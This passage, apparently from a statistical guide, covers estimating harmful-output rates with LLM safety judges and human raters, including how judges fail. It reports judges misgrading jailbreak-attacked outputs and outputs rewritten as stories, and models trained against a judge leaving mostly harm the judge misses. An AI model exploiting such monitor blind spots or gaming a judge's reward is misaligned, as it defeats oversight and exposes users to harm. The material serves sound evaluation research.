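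In these experiments, the labels were already available and the budget paid only for judges. The results therefore show how to divide money among judges, but not how much to spend on human raters. The same formula can include a price for human raters.

MultiPPI also combines grades in a weighted sum, which suits numerical scores better than yes/no verdicts. With two independent judges in the running example, 87% of outputs with two flags are harmful, compared with 4% of those with one. A weighted sum of the two verdicts can't match that jump, so K is only 0.37 instead of 0.70. The evaluator can fix this by adding a third score, with its own weight, for whether both judges flagged the output.

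### What it costs to learn the covariances

One judge and a human rater have three variances and covariances to estimate, and five judges and a rater have 21. Cowen-Breen and colleagues prove that errors in these estimates raise the mean squared error by at most

4 × variance with human labels alone × total covariance error / γ

provided that the total error is no more than γ/2. Here γ is the smallest eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix, which is close to zero when two graders are near duplicates. The guarantee is therefore weakest for exactly the judges whose errors are most alike.

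This limit is too cautious for planning. In the running example, with one judge, it would take roughly 400,000 initial labels to guarantee that the method beats human labels alone. The actual loss is usually small, as the earlier table of wrong guesses for K shows.

A small pilot can reveal shared false alarms but not shared misses. Of 200 randomly chosen outputs, about 196 would be harmless. Two judges would both flag about five of these if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, and probably none or one if their errors were independent. The pilot would contain too few harmful outputs to show whether the judges miss the same ones. Confidence intervals are also less reliable when labels are scarce. With ten labelled examples, MultiPPI still had the lowest mean squared error in the experiments, but its 95% intervals, like those of every other method, contained the true value much less than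 95% of the time.

### Choosing graders for each output

MultiPPI sets how many outputs each combination of graders receives, but not which ones. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) also choose the judges for each output and the probability π that a human labels it. For every combination of judges, they use a labelled calibration set to fit weights that predict the human label, then train a second model to predict the squared error of that prediction from simple features, such as document length.

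When a new output arrives, the method picks the judges and the π that minimize

expected squared error × (1/π − 1) + μ × (price of the judges + h × π)

The first term is the variance the output adds, and h is the price of a human label. The factor μ converts dollars into variance, and a search sets it so that expected spending matches the budget. The estimate then works as in the earlier plans that give every output a labelling probability, except that the weighted combination of judges replaces the single judge's grade.

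Brawand and colleagues compared 15 methods across 47 combinations of task, prices and budget. At the same cost, the new method's intervals were on average 20% narrower than those from labels alone, while those from the best version with one predictor were 15% narrower. Average coverage was 91%, against an intended 90%.

These savings exclude the cost of the calibration labels. Narrowing the interval by 20% just by buying more labels would add about 56% to the main budget, so the method loses its advantage if calibration costs more than that and is used only once. The method makes more sense for repeated monitoring, as long as the error patterns stay the same.

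The method also needs a change when harm is rare, because its error model uses only features available before any judge has graded the output. In the running example, the judge's verdict is the best guide to where human labels are needed. Without that verdict or other informative features, the plan would spread human labels evenly, and the standard error would return to about 0.41 points. An evaluator can avoid this by sending every output to the cheapest judge first and including that judge's verdict among the features.

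### When raters can see the verdict

All these methods rely on human labels that are free of the judge's mistakes. Raters who see the judge's verdict may be drawn towards it, an effect known as anchoring. Suppose they would otherwise label perfectly but give in to the judge on a fraction a of the outputs where they disagree. Then the rate that the study estimates is

(1 − a) × true rate + a × flagged rate

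If raters give in to the judge one time in ten, the estimate in the running example is 2.5% instead of 2%. That bias is almost twice the standard error of the best single-judge plan, and buying more labels doesn't reduce it. K also rises from 0.23 to 0.30, which makes the judge look better than it is and could lead the evaluator to buy fewer human labels next time.

The remedy is to hide the automated judge's verdict from the human raters. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) did this when two people checked 60 test cases from an automated release check. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a benchmark of social bias, annotators first labelled responses on their own, then saw the judge's label and reasoning only for cases where they had disagreed with it. *DyMT-ESB* does not count their second opinions as independent agreement.

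When a plan sends flagged outputs to raters more often than passed ones, the evaluator should mix the two in random order, because a batch of only flagged outputs would reveal the judge's verdict as clearly as a label.

If showing raters the judge's verdict would save enough time to be worth considering, the evaluator can first measure how it affects their labels. The evaluator could use the design of *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), in which five people labelled each of 200 quotations without help, and others labelled them with a language model's suggestions displayed in one of three ways. Comparing how often the two groups disagree with the judge gives an estimate of a. Neither hiding the verdict nor this comparison reveals mistakes that raters and the judge make for the same reason, such as accepting a fluent but false medical answer.

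### Several outputs from one prompt

The standard errors so far also assume that each output comes from a different, randomly chosen prompt. If each prompt instead has n outputs and their true labels have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated rate grows by the factor

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Survey statisticians call this the design effect. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same factor for the votes of agents that tend to be right or wrong together.

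With ten outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the variance is 3.7 times as large as it would be if the outputs were independent. If 2% of outputs are harmful overall, an output has a 31% chance of being harmful when another from the same prompt is. A thousand human labels spread over 100 prompts then give only as much precision as about 270 independent labels, and the standard error rises from 0.44 to 0.85 percentage points.

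Clustering reduces the value of the cheap judge grades most. The best single-judge plan uses about 8,380 outputs. Its standard error is 0.25 points if every output comes from a different prompt, 0.36 with ten outputs per prompt, and 0.80 if the evaluator has only 100 prompts and samples each about 84 times. That last figure is barely better than human labels alone would achieve on the same prompts. The number of prompts then limits precision, so neither more judge grades nor more human labels would help much.

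The problem disappears if the evaluator only wants the rate on those 100 prompts. Differences between prompts then add no uncertainty, and a thousand human labels, ten per prompt, give a standard error of 0.37 points. This is another reason to define the estimand first, since the same data can give a precise estimate for a fixed benchmark but only a rough one for the kind of use it represents.

When new prompts cost money, the best number of outputs per prompt follows another square-root rule. If human raters label every output, it is

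√[(price of a prompt / price of labelling an output) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If writing a prompt costs $20, a label costs $5, and grading errors on outputs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the best number of outputs to grade per prompt is about three. If prompts are free, the evaluator should grade only one output per prompt.

The evaluator also has to calculate the standard error correctly. The simplest way is to average the results for each prompt and then measure how much those averages vary. Counting several judges' correlated votes on the same item as separate observations makes the standard error too small. In repeated samples of 100 comparisons from one benchmark category, Hossain and colleagues found that a test treating ten judges' votes as 1,000 independent observations declared a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that treated each comparison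 as one observation.

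## What if the judge's error rates change between models, prompts or attacks?

Suppose an evaluator measured the judge's specificity as 0.95 on one model's outputs, but on the next model's outputs it is 0.93. The true harmful-output rate is still 2% and the sensitivity is still 0.90. The judge now flags

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.07 = 0.0866

or 8.7% of outputs. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates gives (0.0866 − 0.05)/0.85, or 4.3%, more than double the true rate. Spending the whole $5,000 on judge grades would produce a 95% interval of about 4.1% to 4.5%, and a bigger budget would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

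Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the general formula for this error:

bias = [rate × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − rate) × (old specificity − new specificity)] / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1)

When 2% of outputs are harmful, a change in specificity biases the corrected rate 49 times as much as an equal change in sensitivity. If specificity had risen to 0.97, the corrected rate would have been −0.3%, which is obviously wrong. The error is harder to notice when the result is 4.3%, because that rate is plausible.

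The error rates can shift even if the judge doesn't change, because they are averages over many kinds of output. Suppose the judge flags 4% of short harmless answers and 9% of long ones. Its specificity is then 0.95 for a model whose harmless answers are short 80% of the time, but 0.93 for a model whose harmless answers are short 40% of the time.

### An audit of judges on attacked models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the largest recent check of this problem, compares four judges with 6,642 human labels. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They left some requests unchanged and altered others with automated attacks that optimize the prompt, rewrite it or try many small variations. People then rated the outputs from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more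 counted as harmful.

To compare the judges, the researchers selected 2,746 outputs with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pairing of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. Many judges were close to 50% accuracy. On unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The ranking of attacks by difficulty also changed between models, so an evaluator couldn't correct for the judge's errors with a single adjustment for each attack.

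Moving the judge's threshold would not have helped much either. The audit measured how often a judge scored a harmful output higher than a harmless one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. When JailJudge graded Llama's outputs, it did so between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

The judges also made the same mistakes. Three of them were 51–59% accurate overall, but only 17–30% accurate on outputs that all the other judges got wrong. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

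The judge's false alarms changed which attack looked strongest. The researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people also called harmful. One attack tries thousands of variations of each prompt, which gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

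Multiplying by precision is a rough correction because it ignores harmful outputs that the judge missed. It can also understate the success of an attack that produces several flagged outputs for the same request. If 22% of flags are correct and the flags are independent, at least one of five flagged outputs will be harmful about 70% of the time. The audit recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first.

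### Why "coin flip" overstates the problem

The main limitation is that people in the audit labelled only outputs that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. The 22% comes from this sample, in which 1,437 outputs were harmful and 5,205 were harmless. The harmless outputs are therefore all false alarms by StrongREJECT, and other judges are likely to find them difficult too.

This kind of selection can make a good judge look bad. On a random sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judge in the running example would be right 92.5% of the time. Suppose we keep only outputs that a second judge with the same error rates has flagged, and balance the classes again. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the first judge's accuracy falls to 71%. At a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 58.5%, which is about what the audit found.

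The audit therefore doesn't provide a sensitivity or specificity to use in a correction. It is better evidence that these judges add little when they recheck outputs that another judge has flagged. The four judges are also older open models. The paper gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, though the two batches it describes add up to 6,642. It also swaps the class shares, listing the 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total.

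In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) found much higher accuracy on two other sets of human labels. The best of six judging methods, JADES, breaks each request into smaller questions before scoring the answer. It was right on 92.3% of 400 outputs in one set and 95.2% of 330 outputs in the other. The HarmBench classifier, which had scored 45% and 58% in the examples above, was right on 88.3% of the first set. A judge's measured accuracy can therefore vary widely with how the outputs were chosen.

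Even the results for JADES don't show that a judge's error rates are stable enough for estimating rare harms. JADES flagged 5.8% of harmless outputs in one set and 3.9% in the other. The sets are so small that this difference could easily be chance, but a real shift of that size would roughly double the estimate in the running example.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also offers a benchmark of 41 requests that judges grade more reliably. Restricting the test to them raises average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline the paper reports as 57% in one place and 53% in another. But the evaluator would then be measuring the harmful-output rate only on requests whose answers are easy to grade, which may differ from the rate on the rest.

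### Changes of style, wording and training

A change of writing style alone can shift a judge's error rates. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 50 harmful and 50 harmless outputs and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. A human annotator gave the rewritten outputs almost exactly the same labels as the originals. Bullet points had little effect on the judges' error rates, but stories had a large one, raising the HarmBench classifier's miss rate from 12% to 36%.

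The last column of the table shows what would happen if an evaluator measured each judge's error rates on the original outputs and then used them to correct the flagged rate on outputs written as stories. It assumes that 2% of the stories are actually harmful.

| Judge | Misses, original → story | False alarms, original → story | Corrected rate (truth 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | −11% |
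| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | −14% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | −5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 9% |

The change in false alarms causes nearly all the bias here, although the rise in misses is the striking result in the paper. For the HarmBench classifier, the change in false alarms adds 16 times as much bias as the rise in misses. Each change in false alarms comes from three or four of only 50 harmless outputs, so the last column illustrates the danger but is too uncertain to use as an estimate for any particular judge.

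Real models differ in style too. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of answering safely that two judges often marked as harmful, a mistake they rarely made on other models. A judge's errors can differ between two models even if its accuracy is the same on both. In a constructed example, the judge is 80% accurate on both models and half of each model's outputs are harmful, but the judge flags 46% of one model's outputs and 60% of the other's. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each model and attack.

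Rewording the judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning and had judges grade the same records of AI agents' actions. Among four small judges, rewording flipped up to 9.1% more verdicts than running the judge again did. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such excess. Half the records in the main sample were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary outputs would probably produce fewer flips. Still, an evaluator who edits a judge's prompt should treat the edited version as a new judge.

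Training a model against the judge can lower the judge's sensitivity. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with rewards from Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm, and measured the remaining harm with separate reference judges. In one main run, Jev's confident misses, the harmful answers it confidently passed, fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. But the harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so confident misses made up a growing share of the remaining harm. When the reward was a plain yes or no, confident misses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs.

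Stronger judges didn't solve this problem. In a human audit of 200 outputs, annotators found 10 harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them. Because Jev had already missed all 10, this one-in-ten rate doesn't estimate how often a frontier judge catches harmful outputs in general. The 10 outputs were also borderline, since the two annotators never both called the same one harmful.

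### What each correction needs to stay the same

New labels are expensive, so evaluators may want to reuse old ones. Lee and colleagues list the conditions five estimators require when the labels come from a different set of outputs, and the table applies these conditions to an example. The labels come from an older model with a harmful-output rate of 5%, and the new model's rate is 2%. In the third column, the judge's error rates are the same for both models. In the last column, its specificity falls to 0.93 on the new model.

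| Estimator | What must match between old and new outputs | Only the harmful rate changes | Specificity also falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate, uncorrected | Nothing, but it must equal the true rate | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Old labels alone | Harmful-output rate | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| PPI without a tuned weight | Judge–human differences | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| Harmful shares of flagged and passed outputs | Both of those shares | 3.8% | 4.7% |
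| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 2.0% | 4.3% |

Only Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer when the harmful rate alone changes, because the other methods use quantities that depend on that rate. For example, 49% of flagged outputs are harmful on the older model, compared with 27% on the new one, because the older model produces harmful outputs more often. When the judge's specificity changes too, none of the methods gives the right answer.

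Tuned PPI gives the same answers as the fourth row if the evaluator sets its weight from the old labels. Fiedler shows how to repair it. With old labels, the estimate is

old harmful rate + w × (new flagged rate − old flagged rate)

As in the comparison of two models, an evaluator recovers the true difference by dividing the difference in flagged rates by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so the weight w has to be 1/(sensitivity + specificity − 1). In the example, w is 1.18, and substituting it into the formula gives exactly the Rogan–Gladen estimate. With fresh labels, the most precise weight was only 0.22. Tuned PPI saves money by using the harmful rate among the labeled outputs, which an evaluator can't do if those outputs come from another model.

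The choice between the two methods therefore depends on where the labels come from. With fresh random labels, Rogan–Gladen wastes information, and its standard error was more than twice that of tuned PPI in the earlier comparison. Chen and colleagues, who make the efficiency case for PPI-type methods, leave changes in the harmful rate and in response style to future work. With old labels, Rogan–Gladen is the better choice, but matching the 0.25-point standard error of the best single-judge plan would take about 12,000 old labels and $5,000 of new judge grades. Even then, a shift in specificity of 0.2 percentage points would add a bias almost as large as the standard error.

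Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length, style or type of prompt could change the judge's behavior, and suggest measuring its error rates separately in groups such as short and long answers. This would fully fix the problem in the example with the talkative model, because the judge's behavior within each group didn't change. Measuring by group can't help with a kind of answer that the old labels don't include, such as Claude 2.1's unusual refusals.

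An evaluator can also allow for a range of error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* does this, and extends the method to judges that perform unevenly across types of output. When harm is rare, the resulting range for the true rate of harmful outputs may be too wide to be useful. If the judge flags 6.7% of outputs and its specificity could be anywhere from 0.93 to 0.97, the true rate could be from 0% to 4.3%.

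### A comparison that came out backwards

Fiedler tested reusing labels on two small models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The models were Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The judges saw each model's reasoning with its final answer removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. But one judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's.

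When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen, Gemma wrongly came out 33 points worse than Qwen (95% interval 19 to 49 points). The uncorrected scores also wrongly showed Gemma as worse, but by only 13 points, so reusing Qwen's labels made the error much larger.

With labels from each model, tuned PPI correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points, with an interval from 6 to 24. The labelled questions were a random third of the total, so an unlucky draw is a likely explanation.

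Fiedler recommends comparing sensitivity + specificity − 1 between models before sharing labels, and warns that a small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. This check can miss the problem entirely when harms are rare, so the evaluator needs to check the specificity itself. For example, if the specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.93 while the sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.92, the sum doesn't change, but correcting with the old error rates turns a true rate of 2% into an estimate of 4.4%.

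### Labelling the outputs being measured

An evaluator can avoid all these assumptions by having humans label a random sample of the outputs being measured. Tuned PPI starts from the harmful rate in that sample, which on average equals the true rate. It then adjusts this rate using the difference between the judge's flagged rates on labelled and unlabelled outputs. That difference is zero on average, so the adjustment adds no bias, whatever its weight. The estimate stays correct on average even if the judge is much worse on the new model, because it makes the same kinds of mistakes on the labelled outputs as on the rest.

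The same holds when raters label flagged outputs more often than passed ones, because they still measure each group's harmful share directly.

The judge's errors still affect precision, but only slightly here. If the evaluator follows the best single-judge plan for a specificity of 0.95 and the actual specificity is 0.93, the standard error rises from 0.25 to 0.27 points. The same shift biases the Rogan–Gladen estimate by 2.3 points if the correction uses the old error rates.

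The labelled outputs must come from the model version, prompts and settings that the reported rate describes. If the evaluator changes the model halfway through, labels from the first half can't be used to estimate the judge's error rates in the second. Changing the judge causes less trouble, because the evaluator can run the new judge on the outputs that people have already labelled and recalculate its error rates. When Jev's developer released a new version, Lee, Moon and colleagues regraded 4,324 labelled items for $0.14. The two versions agreed on 98–99% of items in each dataset. But even if only one verdict in 100 changed, the corrected rate in the running example would rise by 1.2 points if every change was a new false alarm.

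Fresh labels become expensive when there are many models. Dividing $5,000 equally among ten models would raise the standard error for each from 0.25 to about 0.80 points, so it helps to know when old labels are still useful.

### When old labels can still help

Labeling some of the new model's flagged outputs is a cheap way to check whether the judge has changed. Suppose the flagged rate has risen from 6.7% to 8.7%. About 45% of flags should be correct if the judge hasn't changed and the model has become more harmful, but only 21% if the extra flags are false alarms caused by a fall in specificity. Labeling forty flagged outputs would cost $200 and find about 18 harmful ones in the first case and 8 in the second, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. Detecting the same fall in specificity by labeling randomly chosen outputs would take about 1,000 harmless outputs and the entire budget.

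Passing this check rules out a large shift, but a small one can still cause bias. An evaluator can combine an estimate from fresh labels with one based on old labels, accepting some bias in return for less variance. If the two estimates are independent, the weight on the old one that minimizes the mean squared error is

fresh variance / (fresh variance + old variance + old bias²)

Suppose the old estimate and the estimate from fresh labels both have a standard error of 0.25 points. If the old estimate has no bias, each should get half the weight, and the combined standard error is 0.18 points. Equal weighting is better than using fresh labels alone if the bias is less than 0.35 points, which requires the specificity to be within about 0.3 percentage points of its old value. If the evaluator thinks a one-percentage-point shift in specificity is more typical, the old estimate should get only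 about 4% of the weight. The bias is unknown, so the evaluator has to judge its likely size from how much the specificity has varied between earlier models.

Using old labels only for the passed outputs is often safer. That group contains few harmful outputs, so the evaluator learns little from fresh labels on it, and a moderate error in its harmful share has a small effect on the total. Suppose a previous model had a harmful-output rate of 3%, the judge has the same error rates on both models, and the evaluator adds 2,000 old labels on the previous model's passed outputs to the usual plan. The old labels then slightly overstate the missed harm, adding a bias of 0.08 points, but the total error still falls from 0.25 to 0.21. Fresh labels on flagged outputs still protect the estimate against a change in false alarms.

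This shortcut is unsafe if the developer trained the new model against the same judge, since the remaining harm may be mostly the kind that the judge misses. Suppose the true rate is 2% for both the old and new models, but the judge's sensitivity has dropped from 0.90 to 0.50. Half of the new model's harmful outputs are then in the passed group, and adding 2,000 labels from the old model would lower the estimate by about 0.6 percentage points. In that case the evaluator should use fresh labels for the passed outputs too, and buy more of them.

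## What if the human raters disagree or are wrong?

Fresh human labels protect an estimate against changes in the judge, but every plan so far has assumed that those labels are right. Suppose instead that the raters are careful but not perfect, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99. If 2% of outputs are harmful, the raters will mark

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0288

or 2.9% of them as harmful, and a third of those marks will be wrong. Dividing the budget differently can't fix this, because the judge's grades only help to predict what the raters would have said. With enough money, every plan converges on 2.9%.

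| Plan for $5,000 | Standard error, perfect raters | Standard error, these raters | Rate it converges on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.44 points | 0.53 points | 2.9% |
| Judge, random labels | 0.41 points | 0.51 points | 2.9% |
| Judge, Neyman's rule | 0.25 points | 0.47 points | 2.9% |

The best plan loses the most precision. Its raters label 543 outputs that the judge passed and wrongly mark about five of them as harmful. Each of these errors adds 0.17 points to the estimate. Each also counts as a miss by the judge, so the judge's sensitivity measured against these raters is 61% instead of 90%. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) describes the same effect in medicine, where doctors overestimate a new test's misses if they ignore the old test's false alarms.

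The bias from rater errors depends on how common harmful outputs are. If 40% of outputs were harmful, the same raters would report 38.6%, which is close enough for most purposes. If 0.1% were harmful, they would report 1.1%. To keep the bias below 0.25 percentage points at a 2% rate, they could wrongly mark at most one in 280 harmless outputs as harmful. Rater errors distort comparisons between models much less. If the raters make the same errors on both models, they would measure a true difference of one point as 0.94 points.

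The Rogan–Gladen correction can also adjust for human raters' errors, and here it gives a rate of (0.0288 − 0.01)/0.94, or 2%. But the evaluator would need to know the raters' specificity to within about a quarter of a percentage point, and someone more reliable than the raters would have to measure it.

### How often safety raters disagree

Real raters disagree far more than this example assumes. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 Americans each label the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, about 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Trust-and-safety experts also labelled every conversation. They disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them, with the experts saying unsafe and the crowd safe on 30%, and the reverse on 4%. Switching from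 the crowd's majority to the experts would therefore raise the measured rate by 26 percentage points.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent check, in which two people gave yes/no labels to the same 1,050 model outputs. They agreed on 92.6% of the outputs, but one marked 161 (15.3%) as harmful and the other 103 (9.8%). From these figures, both people marked 93 outputs, the first alone marked 68 and the second alone marked 10. If both had made random slips at the same rate, the 78 disagreements would have split about evenly, so the first person probably had a lower bar for calling something harmful.

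The language-model judge in that study agreed with the first human rater more often than the two human raters agreed with each other. The judge would have seemed more accurate to an evaluator who had hired only the first rater than to one who had hired only the second.

Raters disagree most on borderline cases. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, individual annotators matched the dataset's label on 88% of simple requests but only 73% of responses written to fall near a rule's boundary. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports only moderate agreement on prompts that a strong safety classifier had misclassified. Agreement would be higher on a random sample of outputs, most of which are plainly harmless. But when only 2% of outputs are harmful, borderline outputs can outnumber clearly harmful ones even if they make up a small share of the total.

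### Slips, unclear rules and different values

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate three causes of disagreement. They trained a simple, readable model to imitate each DICES rater, then compared the rules these models learned with those learned from the expert labels.

Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although they were asked whether the chatbot's reply was safe. Clearer instructions, quality checks or a second look can correct such mistakes.

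In other cases the policy was unclear. Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called these replies safe, but the instructions didn't make clear how to label them. More labels would only show how many raters read the rule each way, so someone has to rewrite the rule.

The remaining differences reflect what people value. When a user argued that the Earth is flat, the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues warn that unclear rules and different values are often hard to tell apart, because clarifying a rule usually means choosing whose values to follow.

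More detailed rules can make labels more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares three human annotators with three leading language models that had read the same detailed definitions. In conversations about non-violent crime, the human annotators were not unanimous about the user's intent 30% of the time, compared with 8% for the models. Some of the models' extra agreement could come from shared mistakes.

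### One true rate or a range of judgements

If raters disagree because of their values, the harmful-output rate depends on who the raters are and how the study combines their labels. Suppose everyone would call the same 1.5% of outputs harmful, and another 5% are borderline outputs that 30% of people would call harmful. Using one randomly chosen rater per output would give a rate of 3% on average, while taking the majority vote of a large random panel would give about 1.5%.

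| How the study decides | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen rater per output | 3.0% |
| Majority of three raters | 2.6% |
| Majority of five raters | 2.3% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 1.5% |
| Any objection from a very large panel | 6.5% |

Nobody in this example has made a mistake. Two studies that use three and five raters are simply measuring slightly different things.

One response is to have an authority settle every disputed case. A company deciding whether an output breaks its written policy needs an answer, and a rater who misread the question has made a mistake rather than expressed a different view of harm. A fixed standard also makes it easier to compare models over time.

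Aroyo and colleagues take the opposing view that disagreement between raters is itself a finding, and they prefer to describe it as diversity rather than assume it is a bias to remove. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) examined eight safety datasets. In six of them, a rater's cultural background helped to predict their labels even after accounting for age, gender and ethnicity. The paper estimates that about 10% of items would probably pass as safe unless the raters included people from the cultures that object. But cultural background accounted for only about 5% of the variance between raters on average, so most differences were between individuals, and recruiting from more countries captures only part of the disagreement.

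Experts disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to agree on how to use them. Only about 27% of the variance in the ratings came from differences between the responses. On the scale for whether a response made its limits clear, one psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 because they rarely reminded the user that they came from an AI, while another thought it was enough to suggest professional help. Averaging their scores gives a number that doesn't reflect either psychiatrist's judgment.

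Raters disagreed most about responses on hallucinations and suicide, although the average gap from the least disputed topic was only 0.14 points. Still, these are topics where an evaluator would most want an expert to settle the matter.

An adjudicated rate makes sense for harms that a rule can describe precisely, such as working instructions for a weapon. For offensive remarks or mental-health advice, it would be more honest to report the average judgement and how much the raters disagree. The evaluator should choose between the two before seeing any results, because in the example above the choice alone can move the rate from 1.5% to 6.5%.

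### A second label or a new output?

Given $5 for one more label, the evaluator can check an output that already has one or label a new output. Suppose n outputs each get r labels from different raters, and the estimate is the average of all the labels. Its variance is

(between + within/r) / n

where "between" is the variance in how likely outputs are to receive a harmful label, and "within" is the average variance among labels on the same output. If obtaining an output costs o and a label costs h, the total cost is n × (o + r × h).

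For a fixed budget, the best r minimizes the variance multiplied by the cost. The number of outputs cancels, leaving

between × o + within × h + r × between × h + within × o / r

Only the last two terms depend on r. One grows with r and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives the same square-root rule as for the number of outputs per prompt:

r = √(within/between × o/h)

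For the raters in the running example, the within-output variance is 0.0107 and the between-output variance is 0.0173. If an output costs $0.05, the formula gives 0.08 labels per output. Each output needs at least one label, so one is best. Labelling 1,000 outputs once gives a standard error of 0.53 percentage points, while labelling 500 twice gives 0.67. A second label would become worthwhile only if each output cost more than about $16, as a long run by an AI agent might.

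Experiments mostly support labeling more items once rather than fewer items repeatedly. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) shows that rankings are more stable when raters judge n documents once each than when they judge half as many twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) finds the same advantage at all 15 budgets it tested, using data on emotions.

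The answer changes if the evaluator wants to know the spread of opinion on each output. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons between two models and found that extra ratings per item helped more under some measures and extra items under others. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues found that measures sensitive to the full distribution of DICES ratings worked best with 40 to 100 labels per conversation.

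Pandita and colleagues also show why the number of raters matters. Most studies treat each label as independent, although one person usually labels many outputs and brings the same habits to all of them. On a set of toxic comments, accounting for this raised the number of labels needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Suppose the percentage of outputs that each rater would label harmful has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across raters. If five people share the work equally, the differences between them alone add a standard error of 0.22 points, however many outputs they label. With 20 people, that falls to 0.11. It is therefore better to hire many raters for a short time and give each a random mix of outputs.

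Ye and colleagues' upper-confidence-bound policy averages several human labels per task. They treat the variation between raters as part of a task's difficulty. Averaging reduces that variation, but it does not reduce any tendency the raters share to over-report harm.

Some outputs still need a second label to find out how often raters make mistakes, and the most useful ones to relabel are those already marked as harmful. In the running example, a second rater would confirm only 63% of those marks. Agreement was no higher in one direction for the pair of raters studied by Mishra and colleagues, where the second confirmed 58% of the first's marks. Relabelling a random sample is much less informative because two raters in the running example would disagree on only about 2% of all outputs.

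The evaluator can also use these checks to correct the estimate. Among 1,000 outputs, the raters mark about 29 as harmful. Getting a second opinion on each, and a third where the first two disagree, takes about 39 more labels and costs about $200. If raters' mistakes are independent, this lowers the expected rate from 2.9% to 1.9%, which is below the true rate because the first rater missed some harmful outputs. Rechecking can't settle real disagreements about what counts as harmful, because the second opinion then depends mostly on which rater gives it.

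### Adding an expert

Suppose an expert costs $50 per output and is always right. Spending the whole $5,000 on experts buys 100 labels and gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the expert should label only a few carefully chosen outputs. You can use the judge's and rater's verdicts to choose them, assuming the judge and rater make errors independently.

| Judge | Rater | Share of all outputs | Share that is really harmful |
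|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Harmful | 1.8% | 97% |
| Flagged | Harmless | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Passed | Harmful | 1.1% | 17% |
| Passed | Harmless | 92.2% | 0.01% |

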